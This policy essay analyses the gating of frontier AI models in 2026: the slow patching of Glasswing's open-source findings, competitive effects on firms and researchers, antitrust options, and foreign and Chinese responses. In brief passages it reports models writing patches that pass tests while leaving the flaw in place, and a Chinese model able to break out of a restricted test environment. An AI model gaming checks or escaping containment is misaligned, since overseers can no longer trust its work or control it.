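In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws. At the time, the maintainers of open-source programs, many of them volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent, but admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

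The situation was worse six months later. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It had also examined the ledger two months earlier, in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Poireault (2026) covered the later review for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

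| Ledger in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

In November, only about 4 per cent of the flaws in the last two columns were marked fixed. Over the previous two months, the number waiting rose by almost 2,800 while maintainers fixed 15.

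The figures make the problem look worse than it is, for several reasons. Most of the 37,966 are only possible flaws. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 and people had checked about 6,000 of them, so comparing the 217 fixes with the full total is misleading. Some reports don't need a fix. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic also says it misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them.

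Many of the reports were also quite new in November, but that can't fully explain why maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws. Anthropic had reported about 2,300 of them by early September. Even if all 217 fixes were for those older reports, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of them after at least two months. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 2,300 may have been duplicates.

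The ledger's biggest gap is that it covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The known results from companies are more encouraging. Besides Mozilla's 271 repairs, the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their working on their own code. But that tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so those customers made a lot of progress without privileged access.

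The length of the head start is harder to measure. In May Anthropic said only that many companies would "soon" have models as capable as Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that there was much of a lead, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results suggest that Mythos was better at complete attacks, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could sometimes carry one out too. In mid-July, just over three months after Glasswing began, the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, though that doesn't prove equal skill at hacking. jhallard estimates that American labs led Chinese ones by about seven months, which would put the end of the head start in early November, almost exactly when VulnCheck counted the 217 fixes.

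On either estimate, defenders had not repaired most of the reported open-source flaws in time. Companies with their own security teams probably did much better, but the backlog still affects them because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code. Attackers do not seem to have exploited many of these flaws so far. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. This may mean that the head start worked, or that attackers still had easier ways in, such as default passwords.

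A longer head start would not help much if defenders lack people to do the repairs, and AI can't yet reliably replace those people. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also breaking something. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Repairs to simpler flaws may be easier to automate, but the researchers concluded that even capable models need close supervision from engineers who know the code.

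Anthropic has recognised the problem and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to "disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software". In October it launched a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time. Gold Eagle could help by catching duplicates before they reach maintainers and telling them which repairs are most urgent.

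The evidence supports briefly delaying the wider release of a model's most dangerous features, provided that the people with early access can repair important software. Maintainers of widely used open-source programs should therefore be near the top of any approved list, and they will need paid help with the repairs as well as access to the model.

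## What gating does to competition at home

Gating access to AI models affects competition among labs, between businesses with early access and those that have to wait, and between labs and some of their own customers. A lab that sells its model to makers of coding or legal software may sell similar software itself. Gating doesn't always favour the biggest companies, since officials are most likely to hold back the lab with the best model.

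### Labs against labs

A lab loses sales while its model is gated, and its competitors may pick them up. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because the leading American labs overtake one another within weeks, a month's delay could erase a lab's lead over its domestic rivals.

The government's framework might also slow a lab's own research. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a model would be kept in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the lab's own. If so, a lab that uses its newest model for research would have to go back to an older one for up to a month, while competitors with nothing under review carried on as usual.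 The loss may be small, because officials asked for models as close to release as possible, and by then the lab may have a newer one.

Gating benefits labs slightly behind the frontier. Axios reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Those companies can release their models whenever they like, and so can developers of open-weight models, though not all of those developers are American. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings on the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

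A review would burden a small frontier lab more than a large one, because much of the cost is the same for a lab of any size. If secure storage, access logs and vetted staff cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the biggest developers already have security teams, government contacts and the infrastructure for controlled early access. A newcomer would have to pay for all of these just as it began to compete with them.

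According to Nolan, smaller and open-source labs also worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. Large labs publicise their cooperation. In July, Forlini notes, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A cautious bank might take that as a sign of government approval, although nobody has published a government verdict on the model that would justify this conclusion.

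### Approved and unapproved customers

Anthropic's first Glasswing partners included a dozen large technology companies, some of which sell security products. A smaller security company without access had to compete with them using a weaker model. Large companies can also get onto an access list more easily, because they have lawyers to fill in the application and staff who already know the officials.

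Officials seem to start from the labs' existing customers. In a lawsuit over government records, the administration described 28 messages sent to labs between 25 June and 17 September 2026 that named trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). If so, officials may never consider a start-up that isn't already a customer. Limited computing power can also keep companies out. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

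The value of early access depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the value of the best tool doubles every *d* months, and an excluded firm is always *h* months behind an approved one. The approved firm's tool is then worth more by a factor of

2^(h/d)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a possible value for *d*. It measures how well models plan AI research experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. A model counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same score with half the computing time. By this measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The rate describes only AI research experiments, so applying it to a bank or a software company assumes that it holds there too.

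| Value doubles every | Basis for the rate | 30-day head start | Six-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the interval | 1.50 times | 11.5 times |
| 3 months | Central estimate since December 2025 | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| 5 months | Slow end of the interval | 1.15 times | 2.3 times |
| 14 months | Trend from 2023 to December 2025 | 1.05 times | 1.35 times |

The slowest rate may fit many businesses best. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing time they used. Quality doubled only every 14.6 months, and the pace did not increase. A company that cares more about getting the best answer than about speed would therefore gain about 5 per cent from a 30-day head start, rather than 26 per cent.

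A better tool also helps only with the work that depends on it. If such work takes up a fifth of a firm's time, a tool 1.26 times as efficient reduces the firm's total working time by about 4 per cent, and one four times as efficient reduces it by 15 per cent. On the other hand, the formula smooths out the jumps in which models improve. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 Sol to themselves for 12 days. The formula puts that advantage at a factor of 1.10, but they may have had a much better tool than anyone else during that time.

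Slow adoption delays the advantage but doesn't necessarily reduce it. If two firms each need three months to rebuild their product around a new model, the one that starts 30 days earlier finishes 30 days earlier. The second firm can catch up if it learns from the first and needs only two months. The first firm may gain nothing if a better public model comes out before it finishes. Long contracts can make a short lead last, though, because a hospital that signs with the first firm for three years won't be looking for another supplier a month later.

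*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock 2026) is the best account from an excluded business. Rothrock founded Legion LegalTech, the legal-software company that sued over the June export order. Legion lost Fable 5 without notice in the middle of four large projects and went 18 days without it. Rothrock says changing models sets development back by weeks, because Legion tunes its software to each model's behaviour. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on Fable, the order would have taken that product offline too.

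The list of approved organisations caused only a small part of this harm. Organisations on it got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls, so for most of the 18 days Legion was at a disadvantage mainly against companies that had built on another lab's model. But the shutdown has had a lasting effect on Legion, because Rothrock has had to consider assigning some of a very small engineering team to work on backups, such as software that can switch between labs or models that run on Legion's own machines. A large company can do this much more easily.

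### Rules that few companies have seen

In September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington nonprofit, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but objected that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

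The complaint is broadly right but slightly exaggerated. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August, and Axios reported that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent supporter of open models, also took part. The companies that attended also gained less than one might expect. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they had seen a draft and sent back edits, but couldn't scan or photograph the final version and now rely largely on memory.

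Being able to edit the draft was probably more useful than seeing the final text. The framework is only seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny, and one of Axios's sources summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". When rules are this vague, companies need to know how officials interpret them, so labs that talk to those officials regularly have a big advantage. In October two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry's influence on the framework, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

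The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over government records on 1 September, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration responded on 30 October. Bot Mutiny reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the material, and that the partner lists would reveal confidential business information. They also wanted to protect internal deliberations and legal advice. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. No court appears to have ruled on their reasons.

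The administration has a good argument for keeping the customer lists confidential, because a company may not want competitors to know what it buys. But officials could publish the conditions for membership without releasing the lists.

Investors have trouble with secret rules too. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Chavez (2026) argues that secret rules favour established firms, because start-ups have no government-relations departments and can't compete for a place on a list whose criteria they can't see. Chavez is a partner in super{set}, a company that founds and funds start-ups, and had built companies under demanding privacy laws in Europe and the United States, but could read those laws in advance. Some of the companies existed only because published rules had created a problem for them to solve.

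Chavez and Rothrock both wrote in support of the lawsuit, and neither gives figures for lost revenue or investment. Chavez says the June shutdown hampered product planning at super{set}'s companies, but he also says the firm was about to finance two new AI start-ups and form a third. So neither the shutdown nor the secrecy had stopped the firm from investing, though both may have made investment riskier.

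### Labs that compete with their own customers

A lab can use a new model before its customers can, and a gate makes most of those customers wait longer. In the meantime, the lab can build its own products with the model, unless the limits on employees' access prevent it.

This matters most in security software. Anthropic sells tools that find and repair software flaws, and it also helps choose which organisations get Mythos. It could keep the model from a competitor and give safety as the reason. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and officials might object if it tried. But while the selection criteria are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it refused access for commercial or security reasons.

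Labs sometimes deny competitors access to their models without any government involvement. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial reason was understandable, but the cutoff still disrupted Windsurf's users.

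The lab can also gain a competitive advantage from what it learns about applicants. An applicant may have to explain what it wants to do with the model, which could reveal an unreleased product, and the lab can then monitor how the applicant uses the model. A lab could reduce this advantage by keeping its vetting staff separate from its product teams. The government could also take a much simpler step than breaking up the company and require that the lab's own commercial products get a restricted model no earlier than approved competitors do.

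A lab's customers can do well even when the lab enters their market. The Information reported rising revenue at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools to financial firms, despite the threat from Claude's finance tools. Rogo and Hebbia don't need a model's most dangerous abilities, though, so they are in a better position than a security company without access to Mythos.

### Researchers outside the labs

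University researchers and independent safety testers compete for discoveries more than for customers. Without access to a restricted model, they can't check its developer's claims or repeat experiments by people who have access. Testing the public version is only a partial substitute, because its safeguards change the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, both models refused one of the eight research tasks. Comparing every model on the other seven tasks barely changed the scores, but a researcher who studies hacking or biology could lose most of an experiment to refusals.

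Anthropic accepts applications to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A university group that wants to study why the model deceives people, or how it behaves when unmonitored, may fit neither category. A researcher who is accepted also depends on the lab's goodwill for access to the next model. VulnCheck could criticise Glasswing freely partly because it worked from a public ledger and didn't need Anthropic's permission.

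Government test results could make up for some of the lost access. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the June executive order. A university without early access would then have to wait for the public release to learn anything the developer chose not to publish.

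A separate approval route for researchers would cost little, since it would involve few people and little computing power. It would need to protect researchers' right to publish, perhaps after a short delay so that developers can fix any dangerous flaw.

### Whether an excluded firm can sue

An excluded firm might first try antitrust law. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. Other railroads couldn't practically serve the city without them. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railroads as owners on reasonable terms, and to let those that didn't join use the facilities on equal terms.

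Lower courts later turned this idea into the essential-facilities doctrine. In the version that a federal appeals court set out in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the firm that sues has to show four things:

- A monopolist controls the facility.
- Competitors can't reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied it to a competitor.
- The monopolist could feasibly have shared it.

Most excluded customers would fail this test. No lab has a monopoly while several sell models of similar ability, and competitors often match a new model within months. A security company could argue that one exceptional model is temporarily a market of its own, but a court might not decide the case until long after competitors had caught up. The doctrine also protects competitors, and many customers don't compete with the lab.

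The Supreme Court has also made it harder to win a case against a single company that refuses to deal. It held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company may generally choose its customers. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of liability and noted that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine. It worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing, and doubted that judges could set good terms. An excluded firm would have a much better case if several labs had agreed to shut it out, as the railroads in St. Louis had done to their rivals, because antitrust law treats agreements between competitors more strictly.

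A government request helps the lab's defence by giving the lab a reason for refusing other than harming a competitor, but it does not make the lab immune. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had set out a formal way to get immunity, and that the companies hadn't used it. A lab would be much better protected by a formal order under the Defense Production Act, which shields companies from damages for complying, than by an informal request to limit a launch, which offers no such shield.

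Suing the government is also difficult, because a firm left off a partner list would have to show that officials, not the lab, made the decision. Officials say labs take part voluntarily, while a lab can answer that it did what the government asked. The 28 messages clearing trusted partners could help settle who decided, but the government is withholding them. Legion is the only excluded customer known to have sued, and Rothrock says it dropped the case after the government withdrew the export order. An excluded firm therefore has no remedy likely to work before the model is out of date.

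### Short gates and clear criteria

Gating has done limited damage to most businesses so far. The public got GPT-5.6 after 12 days, and November's main models reached ordinary customers on launch day. Cheaper public models also catch up quickly. On 24 July, Buntz (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* that Opus 5 cost half as much per token as Fable 5, which had come out 45 days earlier. A small accounting firm that lost Fable in June could therefore have had a better model for many purposes by the end of July. The firm also benefits when approved partners repair the software it uses, even though it never gets the partners' tools.

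The lasting disadvantage falls on a smaller group, mainly security companies and some biomedical start-ups, whose work needs the abilities that public models block. Anthropic has announced no wider release for Mythos 5.2, so an unapproved security company has to wait for a public model to catch up. The wait could easily be longer than 30 days, so fair criteria for joining matter more to this company than a limit on the review period.

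Published criteria would remove much of the unfairness, because a start-up could see what it had to do and an investor could estimate the cost. Rothrock doesn't oppose careful review of powerful models, and says even strict rules are manageable if a business can read them. Some representatives of large companies agree. PYMNTS quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, on the "real need for a formal process". Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, warns that the present system leaves companies exposed to officials suddenly changing their minds.

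Small firms would still have to pay the fixed costs of meeting the criteria. The government could reduce these by accepting a single security check for access to all labs, so that a company with eight employees doesn't have to repeat the vetting at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It could also set a deadline for decisions and require written reasons for a refusal. At the three-month doubling rate, an eligible company that waits three months for an answer has a tool half as good as its approved competitor's.

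## What happens to foreign users and allied governments

An American company that loses access to a model can at least complain to its representatives in Congress, but a foreign company or government depends on American officials who don't answer to it. For countries without a frontier lab, gated access is therefore a question of national security and foreign policy as well as competition.

### Chokepoints and exit

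The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks often run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian financial messaging company through which banks around the world arrange payments. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iran's sanctioned banks, and Iran then had great trouble getting paid for its oil.

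Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now works in much the same way, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. Suppose a French company sells hospitals an app that summarises patients' notes with an American model:

1. The app sends every request to computers that the American lab or its cloud provider controls, because the lab keeps the weights.
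2. American officials order the lab to stop serving foreigners. One letter is enough, whichever cloud company the app uses. In June 2026, customers who reached Anthropic's two models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else.
3. The app stops working. The French company usually has no claim under its contract, because the lab is obeying the law.
4. American officials decide who gets the model back, and can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.
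5. The hospitals and the French government start looking for a supplier that Washington can't switch off.

The panopticon effect applies too. A provider can see the requests it receives, and since 2018 American law has let the authorities demand data from American providers even if they store it abroad. A foreign ministry that drafts documents with an American model has to consider this exposure all the time, not only in a crisis.

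A model is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect. A company can change models on its own, while a bank can't replace SWIFT by itself because it needs to reach all the other banks. The leverage from cutting off AI users therefore depends on how much better the restricted model is than the next one available, and it shrinks as competitors catch up.

The theory also predicts that coercion drives users away, and that repeated coercion does so faster. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for every day without its model, and a shutdown lasts 18 days, as Fable 5's did. A backup system would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. If the company expects a shutdown every ten years, the backup saves it an average of $144,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If the company expects one every five years, the backup saves $288,000 a year and is worth buying. A second shutdown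 could therefore lead many companies to buy backups, even if it were no longer than the first, because they would expect shutdowns more often.

### Reactions to the June shutdown

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies. The Spectator, a British magazine, noted that a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin all lost access at once. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The exemption two weeks later restored Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions. The end of the controls didn't reassure everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance at a pivotal time.

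The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (2026) that ad hoc American controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the article and agree that restricting a model through a letter that gives no reasons pushes users towards rival suppliers.

If the model was as dangerous as officials said, allies benefited from the order too, since a criminal with a hacking tool can attack a hospital in Leeds as easily as one in Ohio. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the model from criminals, but not for keeping it from the people who defend the hospital in Leeds. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that labs set up schemes to preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when the public loses it.

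It is harder to tell whether customers actually left. Competitors offered capable models, which might have given customers a reason to move but isn't evidence that any did. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, wrote in early July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, described it as rapidly closing the gap with the frontier.

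The most relevant figure comes from a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live work on open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, reported the figure in a July letter opposing restrictions on such models. The figure doesn't show when or why the companies chose them, and many may simply have wanted to save money. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes Chinese models' progress abroad to low prices and improving abilities since early 2025, long before the shutdown. The surveyed companies also mostly ran their open models with American providers or on their own hardware. A German company that left the American labs but rented computers from the same American providers would still be under American jurisdiction.

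Customers could also easily switch to another Anthropic model instead of leaving. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted two days after the order that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected. Investors don't seem to have feared that many customers would leave, given the price they paid for Anthropic's shares in November. The shutdown has probably led more companies to arrange a backup than to change their main supplier.

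### Options for a country without a frontier lab

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. All fifty top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. Other governments have roughly five options, which they can combine.

| Option | Indicative cost | Main weakness |
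|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access by treaty | Mostly political concessions | The other government may break its promise |
| Running models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs imported chips and somebody else's model |
| Keeping open weights | Free or cheap to obtain; a few million dollars to adapt a model to a national language | The next version may never come |
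| Regional pooling | Billions of dollars, shared | Members must agree on who may use the computers |
| Training a frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | The cost of keeping up rises every year |

A treaty is the only option that could secure access to the newest American models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend modelling it on energy and defence supply agreements, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. The Netherlands could bargain well because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer. Even a good agreement would depend on American officials keeping to it under pressure.

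A government could run one copy of a strong open-weight model domestically on a few million dollars' worth of chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the strongest such models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each takes up one byte, holding them all requires 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips implies $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. One copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a government that wanted to supply its ministries, hospitals and power companies would need many copies, as well as electricity and staff.

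A country could also license a closed model and run it on its own computers. But the lab would then have to send the weights abroad, and the American government's case for export controls is strongest for weights.

Open weights are the best protection against a sudden cut-off if the country keeps its own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against relying on a download site or a hosted service, because a government can close either one, just as it can close an API. They also warn that an open model's origins may raise security questions. The larger problem is that engineers can adapt the copy to local needs but will still fall behind if developers stop publishing better models.

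Pooling lets small countries share data centres that none could afford alone. The European Union originally planned four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. By November it planned seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is just over €4 billion each, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of that size. But one American company, SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000 newer processors in its Colossus 2 data centre. The EU would still import its chips, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

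Very few countries can realistically train a frontier model. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and 2.4 times a year since 2016. Even at the slower rate, a country that could match the leaders this year would need almost six times the budget in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski think the growth may be slowing. Reproducing an older model also keeps getting cheaper, so a determined country can always build last year's model, but it could usually download a similar one instead.

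Britain, a rich country, is trying a mixture of these approaches. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy a guarantee of continued access to American models.

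Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model at home as a fallback and test it regularly. This is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but an allied defence ministry could hardly choose a Chinese company as its second supplier, so it would depend more on the fallback. An older model is good enough for much routine defensive work, such as sorting alerts, prioritising repairs and reviewing code, but it is less useful against an attacker who has the newest one. Woodward and Rogoyski also think a country with little money would get more protection today from basic security, such as prompt repairs and careful control of passwords, than from training a model.

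### Galileo as a test of assurances

Satellite navigation is a historical test of whether promises of access stop other countries from building their own systems. In 1996 the American government promised the world free civilian GPS. Even after it stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the ability to degrade the signal.

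European governments still approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002. It began offering services in 2016 and cost roughly €10 billion in its first two decades. Russia revived its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, even between friends. They think the problem is worse in AI, because the labs are private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

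Europe built Galileo despite the assurances, but this doesn't prove that assurances are useless, because Europe had other reasons to build it, including work for its space industry and a secure signal for its own governments. Canada and Australia never built a global system, and Japan built a regional one that works alongside GPS. Duplication also had some value as a backup. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers that could use several systems carried on with GPS.

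AI differs from satellite navigation most in how quickly it changes. Europe's Galileo system took 14 years from approval in 2002 to its first services in 2016, and it was still useful because accurate positioning meant much the same as before. A country that took 14 years to match a 2026 model would have wasted its money. Most countries are therefore more likely to respond to American gating by keeping copies of open models than by building an AI equivalent of Galileo.

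### China's controls on its labs and models

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so countries that use these as insurance against Washington depend to some extent on Beijing.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow special rules, including security assessments and registration for many services. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the main regulation commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Xi Jinping kept to this formula in July 2026, when he called for open source and sharing as well as security and controllability. Some observers noticed only the call for openness and concluded that China had settled on it.

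At the same time, Chinese officials were discussing export limits. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that they had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* described a narrower idea that would stop foreigners from downloading certain weights but still let them use the models as a service. RANE added that officials might treat leaks of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law and restrict funding for AI start-ups.

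China's ministries of commerce and science followed on 16 October with a draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries have often used this catalogue to protect fields where China is strong. When they added battery technologies in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* described this as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them.

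China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports, including technology for generating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government functions. Exporting other technologies, such as AI that helps find software flaws, would require a licence.

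The commerce ministry explained how this would affect ordinary models, as Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua:

- Foreigners could use a restricted model through an API, website or app without any export licence.
- A company that installed a restricted model on computers abroad would need a licence, but would get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when it used its own cloud.
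- A company that published its technology as open source would also get an automatic licence, practically as soon as it applied.
- Technology that was already public would be exempt.

Lutnick's letter in June stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left American computers. The Chinese draft lets foreigners use Chinese models but controls the transfer of the technology behind them. This is easier on customers, but it keeps them dependent on a service that Beijing could later restrict.

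The Chinese process was also more open than the American one, at least on paper. The ministries published the draft and took comments until 15 November. According to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, including exports already under way. They must register when they license technology for use abroad, sell it outright, or come under foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, which gives it some of the flexibility that BIS has with its is-informed letters. No final version of the catalogue seems to have appeared by the start of December.

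In practice, open releases have continued under closer supervision. An account linked to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The labs have also become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies have delayed publishing the weights of their best models. MiniMax says its new model, M4, can find previously unknown software flaws and break out of a restricted test environment. It removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, much as Anthropic divides Fable from Mythos.

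### If Beijing restricted open-weight releases

A Chinese ban on new open-weight releases would not affect existing copies. A British hospital could keep using its copy of Kimi K3 as a fallback for years. But if that model was seven months behind the frontier when the ban began, and nobody else released a better open-weight model, the hospital's fallback would be 19 months behind a year later.

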